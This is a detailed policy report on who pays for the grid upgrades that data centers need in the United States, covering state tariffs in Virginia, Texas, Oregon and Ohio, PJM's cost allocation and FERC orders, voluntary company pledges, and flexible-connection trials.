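Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In November 2025 its regulator, the State Corporation Commission, created a customer class called GS-5 for Dominion customers that demand 25 MW or more. The class takes effect on 1 January 2027. Customers in it must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60 percent of their generation demand, according to WYDaily (2025).

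Contracts last 14 years. A customer that closes earlier must pay the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, and one that stays longer must keep paying the minimum. The Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia policy group, reports that customers must also provide collateral and give three years' notice before reducing their demand. Unlike AEP Ohio's tariff, the class is open to any customer that is large enough, so the commission avoided most of the argument about singling out one industry.

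A separate class lets the commission see what these customers cost, but households benefit only if the commission then assigns those costs to the class. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the order for leaving the division of generation costs to Dominion's 2027 rate case. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, made the same complaint. It had also asked for 20-year contracts, but the commission adopted the 14 years Dominion had proposed.

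In July 2026 the commission also ordered Dominion to write a policy for charging data centers for "direct connect" equipment, such as the lines and substations that join them to the transmission network. The order gave Dominion 90 days to propose the details. Customers of all kinds currently share these costs, which are the sort that the Union of Concerned Scientists counted. *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the change could shift hundreds of millions of dollars in costs from the public to data centers.

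The data center would pay upfront, as a contribution in aid of construction, only the costs that its own transmission charges do not cover. If a substation cost $60 million and Dominion expected $45 million from those charges, the data center would pay $15 million in advance. The size of this payment depends heavily on how many years of charges Dominion counts. Money that goes toward the substation can't also help pay for the older shared grid.

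Dominion and the technology companies had asked the commission to give GS-5 time to work before making other changes. Amazon preferred a voluntary option for developers to pay for their own equipment in return for a faster connection. The commission replied that it wanted a "fair and reasonable — but not excessive" allocation, and postponed the question of upgrades deeper in the network.

Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition said the order would continue a trend in which households pay a declining share of transmission costs. Household bills can still rise while that share falls, as in the earlier example of $400 million a year in upgrades.

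### Laws in Texas and Oregon

Ohio and Virginia acted through their regulators. In 2025, the Texas and Oregon legislatures passed laws that told theirs what to do.

Texas's Senate Bill 6 (SB 6) mainly concerns who may connect and on what terms. It applies to new customers of 75 MW or more on the state's main grid. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, provide financial security and contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them. They must also disclose any similar request that, if approved, would lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. This rule directly targets duplicate requests, but it relies on applicants' honesty.

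SB 6 also ordered the review of transmission charges that led to the proposed replacement for 4CP, and it allows compulsory power cuts to new large customers in emergencies.

The commission took until September 2026 to adopt the connection rules. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and extended the deadlines by which projects must start drawing power. Both changes make it easier to hold a place in the queue. In August, Governor Greg Abbott had ordered a pause on new data center connections during an audit of the queue.

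Oregon's POWER Act deals more directly with cost allocation. It requires the state's regulator to put data centers and similar computing customers of 20 MW or more in their own class and to set that class's rates in proportion to the cost of serving it. These customers must sign contracts that last at least 10 years and include a minimum payment. The act covers investor-owned utilities but not the customer-owned cooperatives that serve some of the state's largest data centers.

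| | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia | Oregon's POWER Act | Texas's SB 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25 MW | 25 MW | 20 MW | 75 MW |
| Customers covered | Data centers | Any large customer | Data centers and similar computing | Any large customer |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years | 14 years | At least 10 years | Not set by the law |
| Minimum payment for the grid | Up to 85% | 85% | Required; percentage left to regulators | Left to the commission's rules on transmission charges |

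### Other measures in 2026

Florida also passed a data center law, and the first disputes over it show how much depends on the regulator. Duke Energy Florida asked to postpone setting a rate for large customers. Walt Trierweiler, the state's public counsel, told a hearing that the utility's proposal did not attempt to comply with the law's most basic provisions (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*).

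In Nevada, the proposal came from a customer, Microsoft, which had backed the softer settlement in Ohio. In June it asked for a tariff under which large customers would pay the full cost of infrastructure built specifically for them. *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they would pay standard charges for the wider grid. Because those charges reflect an average price, existing customers could still pay more if the wider grid needed expensive upgrades.

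Pennsylvania's regulator has begun to consider changes to ratemaking, including the return on equity that utilities earn, because of data center growth (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*). The return matters because a tariff that protects customers when a data center leaves may not change the utility's incentive to build. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) covers how other states handle stranded costs.

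Stricter terms evidently do not drive every developer away. In November, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility in the Southeast, announced a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new large-load tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*).

### Costs that the tariffs leave with other customers

A minimum demand charge guarantees that a data center pays its network charge, but does not make that charge high enough to protect households. In the earlier example with $400 million a year of upgrades, an 85 percent minimum would not reduce what households pay, because the data center was already using all the capacity it had reserved. To reduce it, the regulator would have to assign more of the upgrade cost to the data center.

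The tariffs also do little about the cost of regional transmission lines, because federal rules limit what states can do about it. The Virginia order covers the equipment closest to the data center. Chris Miller of the Piedmont Environmental Council told Aton that the order does not settle who pays for billions of dollars in other transmission projects.

The tariffs also do not stop data centers from raising PJM's capacity price. Virginia's 60 percent minimum for generation only helps Dominion recover the cost of supplying a data center. In Ohio, where power is purchased separately, a data center and its neighbors still buy from the same regional market.

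Contracts are also much shorter than the life of the equipment. A utility that spreads the cost of a $100 million substation over 40 years would still need to recover most of it when the contract ended.

| Contract length | Investment still to recover |
|---|---|
| 10 years (Oregon's minimum) | $75 million |
| 12 years (AEP Ohio's maximum initial term) | $70 million |
| 14 years (Virginia) | $65 million |
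| 20 years (the Piedmont council's proposal) | $50 million |

The loss would be smaller if another customer took over the substation, which is likely where demand is growing. A regulator could also have the data center pay for more of the equipment in advance, or let the utility recover the equipment's cost over the length of the contract. Either option would raise the data center's early payments, but its owner would have less reason to object to a long contract, since little of the cost would remain to be recovered at the end.

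A minimum below 100 percent leaves a further gap. If the 500 MW data center in the example needed $400 million of equipment instead of $300 million, the first-year cost would be about $57 million. The data center would cover that at full use, when it would pay $60 million, but at the 85 percent minimum it would pay $51 million, leaving other customers to pay about $6 million. A 100 percent minimum would close that gap, but the data center would pay for power it could not always use, since few sites draw their full contracted amount all the time.

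There is little evidence yet on how the tariffs perform when a data center closes or falls far short of its plans. Most are less than two years old, and experts told Utility Dive it was too soon to know whether they were working. Lea Márquez Peterson, an Arizona regulator, said officials had promised for years that growth would pay for growth, and that "customers are asking for proof" (Howland, 2026, *Arizona’s longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets*). AEP Ohio can show that fewer developers signed contracts than made requests. To show that the tariff protected other customers, it would also need to publish what it spent on the data centers that signed and what they paid.

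## Shared transmission lines, federal rules and company pledges in the United States

State tariffs have little effect on the cost of a line that serves several states, because federal rules divide that cost among utilities before any state regulator decides which customers pay.

### Federal and state powers

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States keep authority over retail sales, local distribution and power plants. Households and most data centers buy their power at retail, so state commissions set their rates. But those rates include transmission charges that FERC regulates.

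The US Supreme Court held in *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986) that states must let utilities recover federally approved wholesale costs from retail customers. States can still choose which retail customers pay. FERC listed retail rate design among the matters that belong exclusively to the states, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

Under this division, customers in one state can end up paying for a line that data centers in another state need. Suppose data centers in Virginia need a new line and PJM assigns part of its cost to a utility in Maryland. Maryland's commission has to let the utility collect the money, but it has no power over a data center in Virginia. Virginia's commission can charge the data center, but only for Virginia's share. FERC could change how much each state pays, but it doesn't decide which retail customers pay in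 either state.

The gap can also occur within a single state. In the AES Ohio case described earlier, FERC left recovery of the cost of a data center's network upgrades to a state tariff.

### How PJM divides the cost of a regional line

PJM once charged the whole cost of its largest new lines to all its utilities in proportion to their demand. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected this method because FERC had not shown that utilities in the Midwest would benefit enough from lines in the East. The court required benefits to be at least roughly in line with costs. PJM now uses what Climate Solutions Law (2026) calls a hybrid method for lines needed for reliability:

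1. PJM classifies the project by voltage. Regional facilities are lines of 500,000 volts or more, and pairs of 345,000-volt circuits on the same towers.
2. It divides half the cost of a regional facility among its zones according to their peak demand. A zone is usually one utility's territory.
3. It divides the other half by estimated use of the line. A computer model calculates how much of the power going to each zone would flow over the new line.
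4. For most lower-voltage projects, it divides the whole cost by estimated use.
5. Utilities and other power suppliers in each zone pay the zone's share, and state regulators decide how regulated utilities recover it from their customers.

To estimate a zone's use of a new line, PJM first uses a model to find the zone's distribution factor, the fraction of each additional megawatt delivered to the zone that travels over the line. PJM then multiplies that fraction by the zone's peak demand. A zone with a peak of 20,000 MW and a factor of 20 percent has an estimated use of 4,000 MW.

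In the simplified example below, PJM orders a $1,000 million regional line, mainly to supply data centers in the host zone.

| | Host zone | Neighboring zone | Rest of PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 20,000 MW | 10,000 MW | 70,000 MW |
| Half of the cost, divided by peak demand | $100 million | $50 million | $350 million |
| Estimated use of the line | 4,000 MW | 1,000 MW | None |
| Half of the cost, divided by use | $400 million | $100 million | $0 |
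| Total | $500 million | $150 million | $350 million |

The host zone pays half the cost, although it has only a fifth of the region's demand. The formula assigns costs only to zones and does not identify the data centers within them. If data centers account for 5,000 MW of the host zone's peak and the state also divides costs by peak demand, they pay $125 million. Other customers pay the remaining $875 million, including $500 million from customers outside the host zone.

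PJM updates the shares every year, so the host zone pays more as its data centers grow. If the data centers added another 10,000 MW and the distribution factors stayed the same, the zone's share would rise to about $565 million.

There is a good argument for sharing some of the cost, because a large line can keep power flowing to distant zones when a storm damages another route, and its users will change over 40 years. But the half-and-half rule assumes the same proportion of shared benefit for every regional line, even one that PJM would not have ordered without a particular cluster of data centers.

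How to measure use is also in dispute. Several New York utilities and transmission companies persuaded a court in 2022 to send earlier PJM decisions back to FERC. In March 2026 FERC rejected a proposed rule change and a settlement and asked for more evidence, Climate Solutions Law reports. One open question is how to charge for projects that fix short-circuit problems, in which a fault could send more current through equipment than the equipment can safely interrupt. The ordinary flow of power over a line may not show who benefits from such a project. PJM (2026) told FERC in June that the flow-based method is still reasonable for these projects and consistent with cost causation.

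### Objections from states with fewer data centers

In December 2023, PJM approved a $5 billion package of lines, partly because of data centers in Virginia. If every line qualified as a regional facility, PJM's formula would split $2.5 billion of the cost among its zones based on peak demand alone. A zone in another state with 4 percent of PJM's peak demand would owe $100 million of that, even if the model showed that none of its power flowed over the new lines.

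Maryland's advocate for household customers has challenged this kind of result at FERC, in the complaint that contains the $1.6 billion estimate mentioned earlier. The advocate's case is strongest for lines that PJM's planning studies link to demand from data centers elsewhere, and weaker for lines that also replace aging equipment or relieve congestion in Maryland.

Consumer advocates from five states raised a related objection in July 2026. They said FERC's main order to PJM on large customers failed to address who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

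For future long-term lines, states and utilities may agree on a different cost-sharing formula. A committee of PJM states and the utilities that own the lines asked FERC for more time and for mediation, according to PRIA's *PJM Utilities Ask for Extra Time on Cost-Sharing Rules*. Agreeing in advance would keep the parties from arguing over each package after PJM chooses it, but 13 states and Washington, DC, which have very different numbers of data centers, would have to accept the formula.

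### FERC's proceeding on large loads

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to speed up grid connections for large customers such as data centers. His proposal covered loads above 20 MW and would have made them pay the full cost of the network upgrades assigned to them. It also challenged the authority of the states, which had largely controlled how retail customers connect.

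On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM, rather than issuing a national rule. The main Texas grid is outside its authority. Each order requires the operator either to defend its existing rules or to propose better ones. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) describe the orders as less than the Trump administration wanted.

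The law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* stresses that the orders do not themselves change any operator's rules. A single rule would have been more consistent, but FERC chose separate orders because it expected them to be faster and to allow for regional differences. White & Case says FERC left Wright's original proceeding open for regions without a grid operator, which include much of the South and West.

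The order to PJM contains the most detailed federal proposal so far for dividing grid costs between data centers and other customers. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes its main elements:

- A large load could be a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69,000 volts.
- Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee, meet readiness requirements that become stricter as the study proceeds, and disclose similar requests for the same project.
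- PJM would publish the network upgrades needed for each request, with cost estimates, in a searchable database.
- The customer would sign a cost recovery agreement with PJM and the owner of the lines, and provide collateral.

The database would provide evidence that the Union of Concerned Scientists lacked, which made its count of connection costs uncertain. With a list of upgrades for each request, regulators and researchers could check which costs a data center caused, though they would still need to know what the data center paid.

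The cost recovery agreement could affect household bills more. To protect other transmission customers from stranded costs, FERC directed PJM to consider an agreement under which the large customer bears the risk and responsibility for all costs of its transmission service, including network upgrades.

How much that protects other customers depends on how PJM calculates the minimum payment. FERC's preliminary view is that PJM should base it on the megawatts the customer requests, although FERC would consider other methods. In the earlier example with $400 million a year of upgrades, a payment based on the average network charge would leave other customers to cover $167 million a year, while a payment based on the cost of the upgrades would cover the full $400 million. The data center would owe either minimum even if it used less power than planned.

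PJM and the other operators originally had until 17 August to respond, with a possible pause of up to 90 days. They filed their main proposals on 16 November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review. FERC had suggested that studies for large customers take no more than 60 to 90 days. A joint review could find upgrades that serve both a data center and a new power plant, but it would do less to speed up connections.

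Under the June order, other parties have 30 days to respond to the filings, so in early December 2026 the new charges and agreements are still proposals. PJM's existing rules apply until FERC accepts new ones.

### Data centers beside power plants

A data center can avoid part of the grid by connecting directly to a power plant, which is called co-location. Grid companies want co-located data centers to pay for transmission because these data centers still rely on the grid for stability and for backup when the plant shuts down.

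FERC's first large case of this kind came in November 2024, when it rejected an agreement to expand supplies from Pennsylvania's Susquehanna nuclear plant to an Amazon data center. FERC's chairman at the time called the arrangement the "first of its kind", according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*. The plant's owner took the case to a federal appeals court, where FERC defended its orders in an October 2025 filing, *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. FERC's later orders set terms for the whole PJM region rather than for a single agreement.

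On 18 December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they did not set out clear or consistent rates and terms for such arrangements (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025)). It ordered PJM to offer three new services alongside its ordinary network service.

| Service | What the data center can draw from the grid | How PJM treats it |
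|---|---|---|
| Network service | Its full demand | Charges for the full demand, including power from the plant next door |
| Interim service | Its full demand when the grid has room | Moves it to network service once upgrades are complete |
| Firm contract demand | Up to a reserved amount | Plans the grid for that amount and bases the price on the network charge |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to a reserved amount when the grid has room | Can cut it before firm customers; FERC expects a lower price |

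If the network charge were $10 per kilowatt a month, a 500 MW data center beside a nuclear plant would pay $5 million a month for network service. If it instead reserved 100 MW of firm contract demand, it would pay $1 million a month, and PJM would have to plan for a draw of only 100 MW. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) notes that customers who choose the new services must accept enforceable limits on how much power they draw from the grid.

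The limits must be reliable, because the grid may not have room for the other 400 MW when the plant fails. In its June 2026 order on requests to reconsider the December decision, FERC required equipment that keeps customers within their reservations. It also approved a penalty rate of twice the firm rate for drawing more than they reserved. A customer that twice fails to cut its draw when ordered, or whose equipment twice malfunctions, would lose access to the new services. PJM had wanted to remove customers after one failure, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

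FERC also limited an older way to avoid transmission charges. PJM's rules had let customers subtract any amount of on-site generation from their billed demand, but they can now subtract only up to 50 MW at each location. A data center that uses 500 MW and generates all of it on site could once have reduced its billed demand to zero. If it took network service under the new limit, PJM would bill it for 450 MW. Customers with contracts in place on 18 December 2025 can keep the old terms until those contracts end.

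A data center can still choose non-firm contract demand and reserve 0 MW. It would pay some charges for grid stability, but FERC found too little evidence to justify also charging the data center for the support that helps it stay synchronized with the grid. FERC invited parties to file new proposals or complaints if this proves unfair. Commissioner Judy Chang was concerned that co-located data centers could shift transmission costs to others, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

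The June order largely upheld the December decision, and both are now open to challenge in court. They bind PJM, but data centers can't buy the new services yet. PJM proposed to start offering them on 1 June 2029, partly because it has to change its capacity market and software. FERC urged it to consider an earlier date and asked for more filings on prices and procedures.

### Making data centers fund new power plants

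The White House and governors in the PJM region have focused on generation costs. In January 2026 they jointly urged PJM to hold a special auction for new power plants, offer contracts of up to 15 years instead of the one-year contracts in its regular auction, and charge the cost to data centers that had not arranged their own supply.

PJM filed its version of the plan on 31 July, after its regular capacity auction fell 6,831 MW short. The average price under the plan would be no more than $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. At that maximum, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

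Assigning the cost to data centers involves the same division between federal and state authority as transmission, because power suppliers recover the cost from retail customers. Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) reports that PJM believes the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) includes a limited exemption for some areas where the state does not regulate the distributor's rates and the distributor can show that it cannot assign the cost properly.

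FERC accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months. It ordered a hearing on how to allocate costs, what collateral power suppliers must provide, and what transmission owners must do if they leave PJM, according to Troutman Energy Report. The following month the Energy Department asked for better tracking of data center projects. It told FERC that knowing whether a project had opened, shrunk or been canceled could help assign generation costs to the customers responsible, as Howland reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

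PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October and hopes to begin buying power on 1 March 2027. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes changes to how costs are divided, the credit rules and the duties of suppliers that leave. The amount PJM will buy has become uncertain. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

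At the maximum average price, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year. If PJM had signed 15-year contracts for the original amount and the lower forecast proved right, someone would have had to pay for more than 6,000 MW of unneeded capacity. A rule that charges data centers gives little protection if the forecasted ones never open.

FERC also rejected most of a separate PJM plan in October. The plan would have let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply, provided they were cut off first when power was scarce (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Strike Two*). FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore needs states to help protect retail customers, but cannot take over the states' role if they don't cooperate.

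Some members of Congress want to keep data centers off the shared grid. The GRID Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026, would require new data centers to use separate power sources. A data center with no grid connection would not need network upgrades or buy from PJM's capacity market. But it would contribute nothing to the fixed costs of the existing grid, even where the grid had spare capacity, and it could still raise the price of gas and generating equipment.

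### What the companies have promised

Technology companies have made their own promises while these proceedings continue. In its *Community-First AI Infrastructure* plan, announced in January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, including the grid equipment they need. Regulators would still decide how much the company pays.

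Anthropic, the AI company that develops Claude, made a more specific promise in February to pay the full cost of grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly electricity charges. It also promised to help bring new generation online and, until then, to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover the price increases its demand caused. The commitments apply to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was exploring what to do.

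In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* at the White House. They agreed to supply or buy new power generation for their data centers, pay for the grid upgrades they require, and negotiate separate rates with utilities. They also agreed to pay for the power and equipment built for them whether or not they use it.

| Pledge | Grid costs | Generation costs | Who decides what the company owes |
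|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rates that cover the cost of service | Included in those rates | Utilities and regulators |
| Anthropic | All upgrades needed to connect its data centers | New supply, or payment for price increases it causes | Utilities, with outside experts for price effects |
| White House pledge | All upgrades its data centers require | New supply that the company builds or buys | The company and its utility, subject to regulators |

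The pledges are voluntary and give households no contract to enforce. They also don't require companies to publish their payments, so outsiders can't easily check what was paid. A fair count of what a company paid because of its pledge would exclude charges it already owed under tariffs like those in Ohio and Virginia, but confidential contracts make this difficult.

A pledge becomes binding when its terms enter a contract or a tariff, such as the one Microsoft proposed in Nevada. FERC's proposed cost recovery agreements would include much the same commitments as the White House pledge, but they would require collateral and would also apply to companies that never signed the pledge.

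### The case for and against relying on pledges

Companies can act faster than regulators. FERC has spent more than a year on rules for large customers, and PJM's services for co-located data centers may not start until 2029. A company can agree now to pay for a substation in advance. It can also offer to cover costs that no state tariff currently charges it, such as its effect on other customers' capacity prices. If it makes these promises publicly, a state commission can ask it to put the same terms in writing when it applies for service.

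Past disputes are a reason for caution about the pledges. Before the 2026 pledges, Microsoft, Amazon and Google supported the weaker settlement in Ohio. Companies can change their policies, but this shows that they may disagree with consumer advocates about what paying their full share means. Many data centers also belong to developers that lease them to technology companies, and a pledge protects other customers only if someone with enough money is legally responsible for the bill.

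Price effects are also hard to measure. The market monitor estimates $6.3 billion in added capacity charges for 2028/29. Divided evenly across the data center load in PJM's forecast, that is about $147 million for a 500 MW data center, including the roughly $59 million it would pay for its own capacity. The remaining $88 million is one estimate of what it should offer other customers.

But PJM was so short of power in that auction that removing one 500 MW data center would have left the price at its cap. An expert looking only at that data center could correctly conclude that it had no effect on the price. If every company used this method, none of them would pay for the $6.3 billion they caused together. Even an honest company's pledge to cover price increases therefore needs an agreed formula.

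For regional lines, even a company willing to pay may have no way to get the money to all the customers who share the cost. In the $1,000 million example, data centers in the host zone pay $125 million through normal charges. If they offered the other $875 million to their local utility, the host state's regulator could use $375 million of it to reduce its own customers' bills. Getting the remaining $500 million to customers in other zones would require a payment arrangement under PJM's federally regulated rules.

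## Flexible connections and on-site power as ways to need fewer upgrades

Grid companies size lines and substations for the few hours when demand is highest. If a data center agrees to draw less power in those hours, the company may be able to serve it with existing equipment, which would avoid the cost of an upgrade. This arrangement is called a flexible connection. The usual arrangement, a firm connection, entitles the customer to its full power at any time.

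### What a few hours are worth

The hypothetical grid used earlier costs $1,000 million a year and serves a peak of 5,000 MW, of which households draw 80 percent. Suppose demand exceeds 4,000 MW in only 100 hours of the year. The grid then has room for a 1,000 MW data center during the rest of the year, and if the data center cuts back enough in those 100 hours, the peak stays at 5,000 MW.

| Data center's connection | Yearly cost of the grid | Data center pays | Households pay |
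|---|---|---|---|
| Not connected | $1,000 million | – | $800 million |
| Firm, with $400 million a year of upgrades | $1,400 million | $233 million | $933 million |
| Flexible, no upgrades, charged only for its draw at the peak | $1,000 million | $0 | $800 million |
| Flexible, no upgrades, charged half the old average price per MW | $1,000 million | $100 million | $720 million |

A data center's flexibility alone keeps households from being worse off, but for them to benefit, the data center must also pay something toward the grid it uses for the rest of the year.

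The grid company must also be able to count on cuts in power use when it plans. Some large customers in Texas shut off at the peak just to avoid charges, but that comes too late to save the cost of upgrades already built.

Many flexible connections only postpone an upgrade. The data center accepts power cuts for a few years, then moves to firm service when the new equipment is ready. On the assumptions used earlier, postponing a $100 million substation by five years still spares customers about $69 million in charges over those years. It also gives the utility time to see whether the data center needs the substation.

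### The Duke University study

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, gives the best-known estimate of how much demand could connect this way. It uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in each area. Together they serve 95 percent of US peak demand.

The researchers assumed that each area could serve its highest summer and winter demand of those nine years, but no more. They added a constant new load to every hour and counted any excess over the limit as power that the new customers would have to give up:

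curtailment rate = sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − P) / (8,760 × L)

Here D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new load and P is the peak for that season. For each area, the researchers searched for the L at which the rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

| Energy the new load gives up | Equivalent in hours of full shutdown | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut | New load that fits |
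|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours | 126 GW |
| 5% | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 215 GW |

The lowest limit on cuts, 0.25 percent of a year's energy, equals about 22 hours of full shutdown (0.0025 × 8,760). In practice, the cuts would be smaller but spread over more time, averaging about a quarter of the new load over 85 hours. The 76 GW that could connect on those terms is about 10 percent of national peak demand. The grid has room for it because average demand in these areas is only about 53 percent of the peak.

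For grid costs, the study's main weakness is that it leaves out transmission limits. It examines whether the country has enough generating capacity, but not whether the wires can deliver the power to a particular site. Norris and colleagues warn that their results do not mean these loads could connect without any network expansion.

Suppose a local line can carry 800 MW and the homes on it draw between 150 and 350 MW. A 500 MW data center would overload the line only when the homes draw more than 300 MW, perhaps a few dozen hours a year, so drawing less from the grid in those hours could replace an upgrade. If the line could carry only 600 MW, the data center would overload it every hour of the year and would need a bigger line, even if the national grid had plenty of spare capacity.

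Other simplifications could make the estimate of spare capacity too high. The researchers ignored how quickly power plants can change their output, and they assumed that the riskiest hours are those with the highest demand, which is becoming less true as solar power grows. The estimate could also be too low, because system planners keep reserves above the highest peak on record and data centers do not draw full power around the clock. Data centers will also have to share the spare capacity with factories, heat pumps and electric cars.

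### Trials of flexible data centers

Much of an AI data center's work can wait. Training a model takes days or weeks, and the operator can save progress, pause and resume later. The operator has to answer users' questions right away, but may be able to send them to another data center.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 test of this on 256 AI chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. On two days when local utilities were nearing peak demand, software cut the chips' power by 25 percent for three hours. It slowed some chips, paused some jobs and gave others fewer chips. The researchers had sorted the jobs by how much slowdown their users would accept, from none to 50 percent, and every job stayed within its limit. They left real-time services alone.

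A later trial in London was more demanding. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) ran 96 newer chips for five days while EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests for power cuts, some without warning. One request was modeled on the surge in demand when millions of British viewers put the kettle on during a televised football match. The software met all 200-plus power targets in the requests. It cut power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds in a simulated emergency, and by 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours in longer tests.

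Williams and colleagues also moved work from Virginia to Illinois. They limited the power of a 60 kW cluster in Virginia for three hours, and requests from simulated users shifted automatically to a twin cluster in Chicago. Users in Virginia waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to start. Chicago's power use rose by only 3.1 kW, so the experiment tested the method on a small shift.

These results are good, but the trials were very small. The London cluster drew 130 kW, or 0.13% of the load of a 100 MW data center, and none of the trials controlled a whole building, including its cooling. Employees of Emerald AI, which sells the software, led both studies.

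The cuts were also shallower than the Duke scenarios sometimes require. Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that cuts of roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW of new load. Duke's result for the 0.5 percent limit is similar, but 25 percent is only the average cut in that scenario. The new load would have to fall by more than a quarter in about 71 of the 177 hours, and by more than half in about 22 of them. If data centers could never cut by more than a quarter, the grid would therefore have room for less than Duke's 98 GW.

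Batteries and generators can supply the rest. If a 500 MW data center has to halve its draw for three hours and software provides half of that cut, a battery must supply the other 125 MW, or 375 megawatt-hours over the three hours. The operator has to recharge it after the peak. The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Operators need them anyway, because AI servers' power draw can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second.

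Most large data centers already have backup generators, usually diesel. Running them when demand peaks lets the computers keep working while the site draws less from the grid. Norris and colleagues list data centers in North America, Ireland, Australia, South Korea and Japan that have taken part in schemes that pay them to reduce demand, some of them with on-site batteries and generators.

### The terms on offer

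Texas has gone furthest in writing flexibility into its connection rules. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies many large connection requests together and offers customers two optional ways to reduce their strain on the transmission grid.

One is for sites that bring their own generation. The law firm Beatty & Wozniak explains that the site accepts an enforceable limit on what it draws from the grid, after subtracting its own plant's output. New generators at the site must still go through the usual connection process for power plants.

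The other is for customers that let ERCOT control part of their demand. According to Willkie's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), the study gives each data center a guaranteed amount of power, which for many will be far below what they want. To draw more, they must register as controllable loads. A data center that wants 500 MW and has a guarantee of 200 MW could run at 500 MW when the lines have room, but would have to reduce the other 300 MW when ERCOT instructs it to.

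Neither option has much of a track record yet. Texas regulators approved both on 18 June 2026, and the one for sites with their own generation took effect on 11 July. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) estimates that the systems for controllable loads will take 8 to 12 months to build. In August, ERCOT postponed the next phase of Batch Zero until the state finished the audit Governor Abbott had ordered. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) leaves open whether Texas can connect large customers as quickly as it has connected power plants.

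In California, the utility PG&E's Flex Connect pilot connects large customers sooner if they reduce their draw when the local system is constrained. According to National Law Review, customers on PJM's interim service for data centers beside power plants will pay the full network charge but no capacity charge, and must accept cuts before an emergency begins. The service lets them start earlier but doesn't lower their network charge, so they contribute as much to the shared grid as a firm customer would.

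### Compulsory cuts in Texas

Texas can also cut off large customers that never chose a flexible connection. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires that, when ERCOT has to order blackouts, local utilities be able to disconnect most customers that joined the transmission grid after 31 December 2025. Certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities are exempt. This rule has no size threshold, unlike much of the law.

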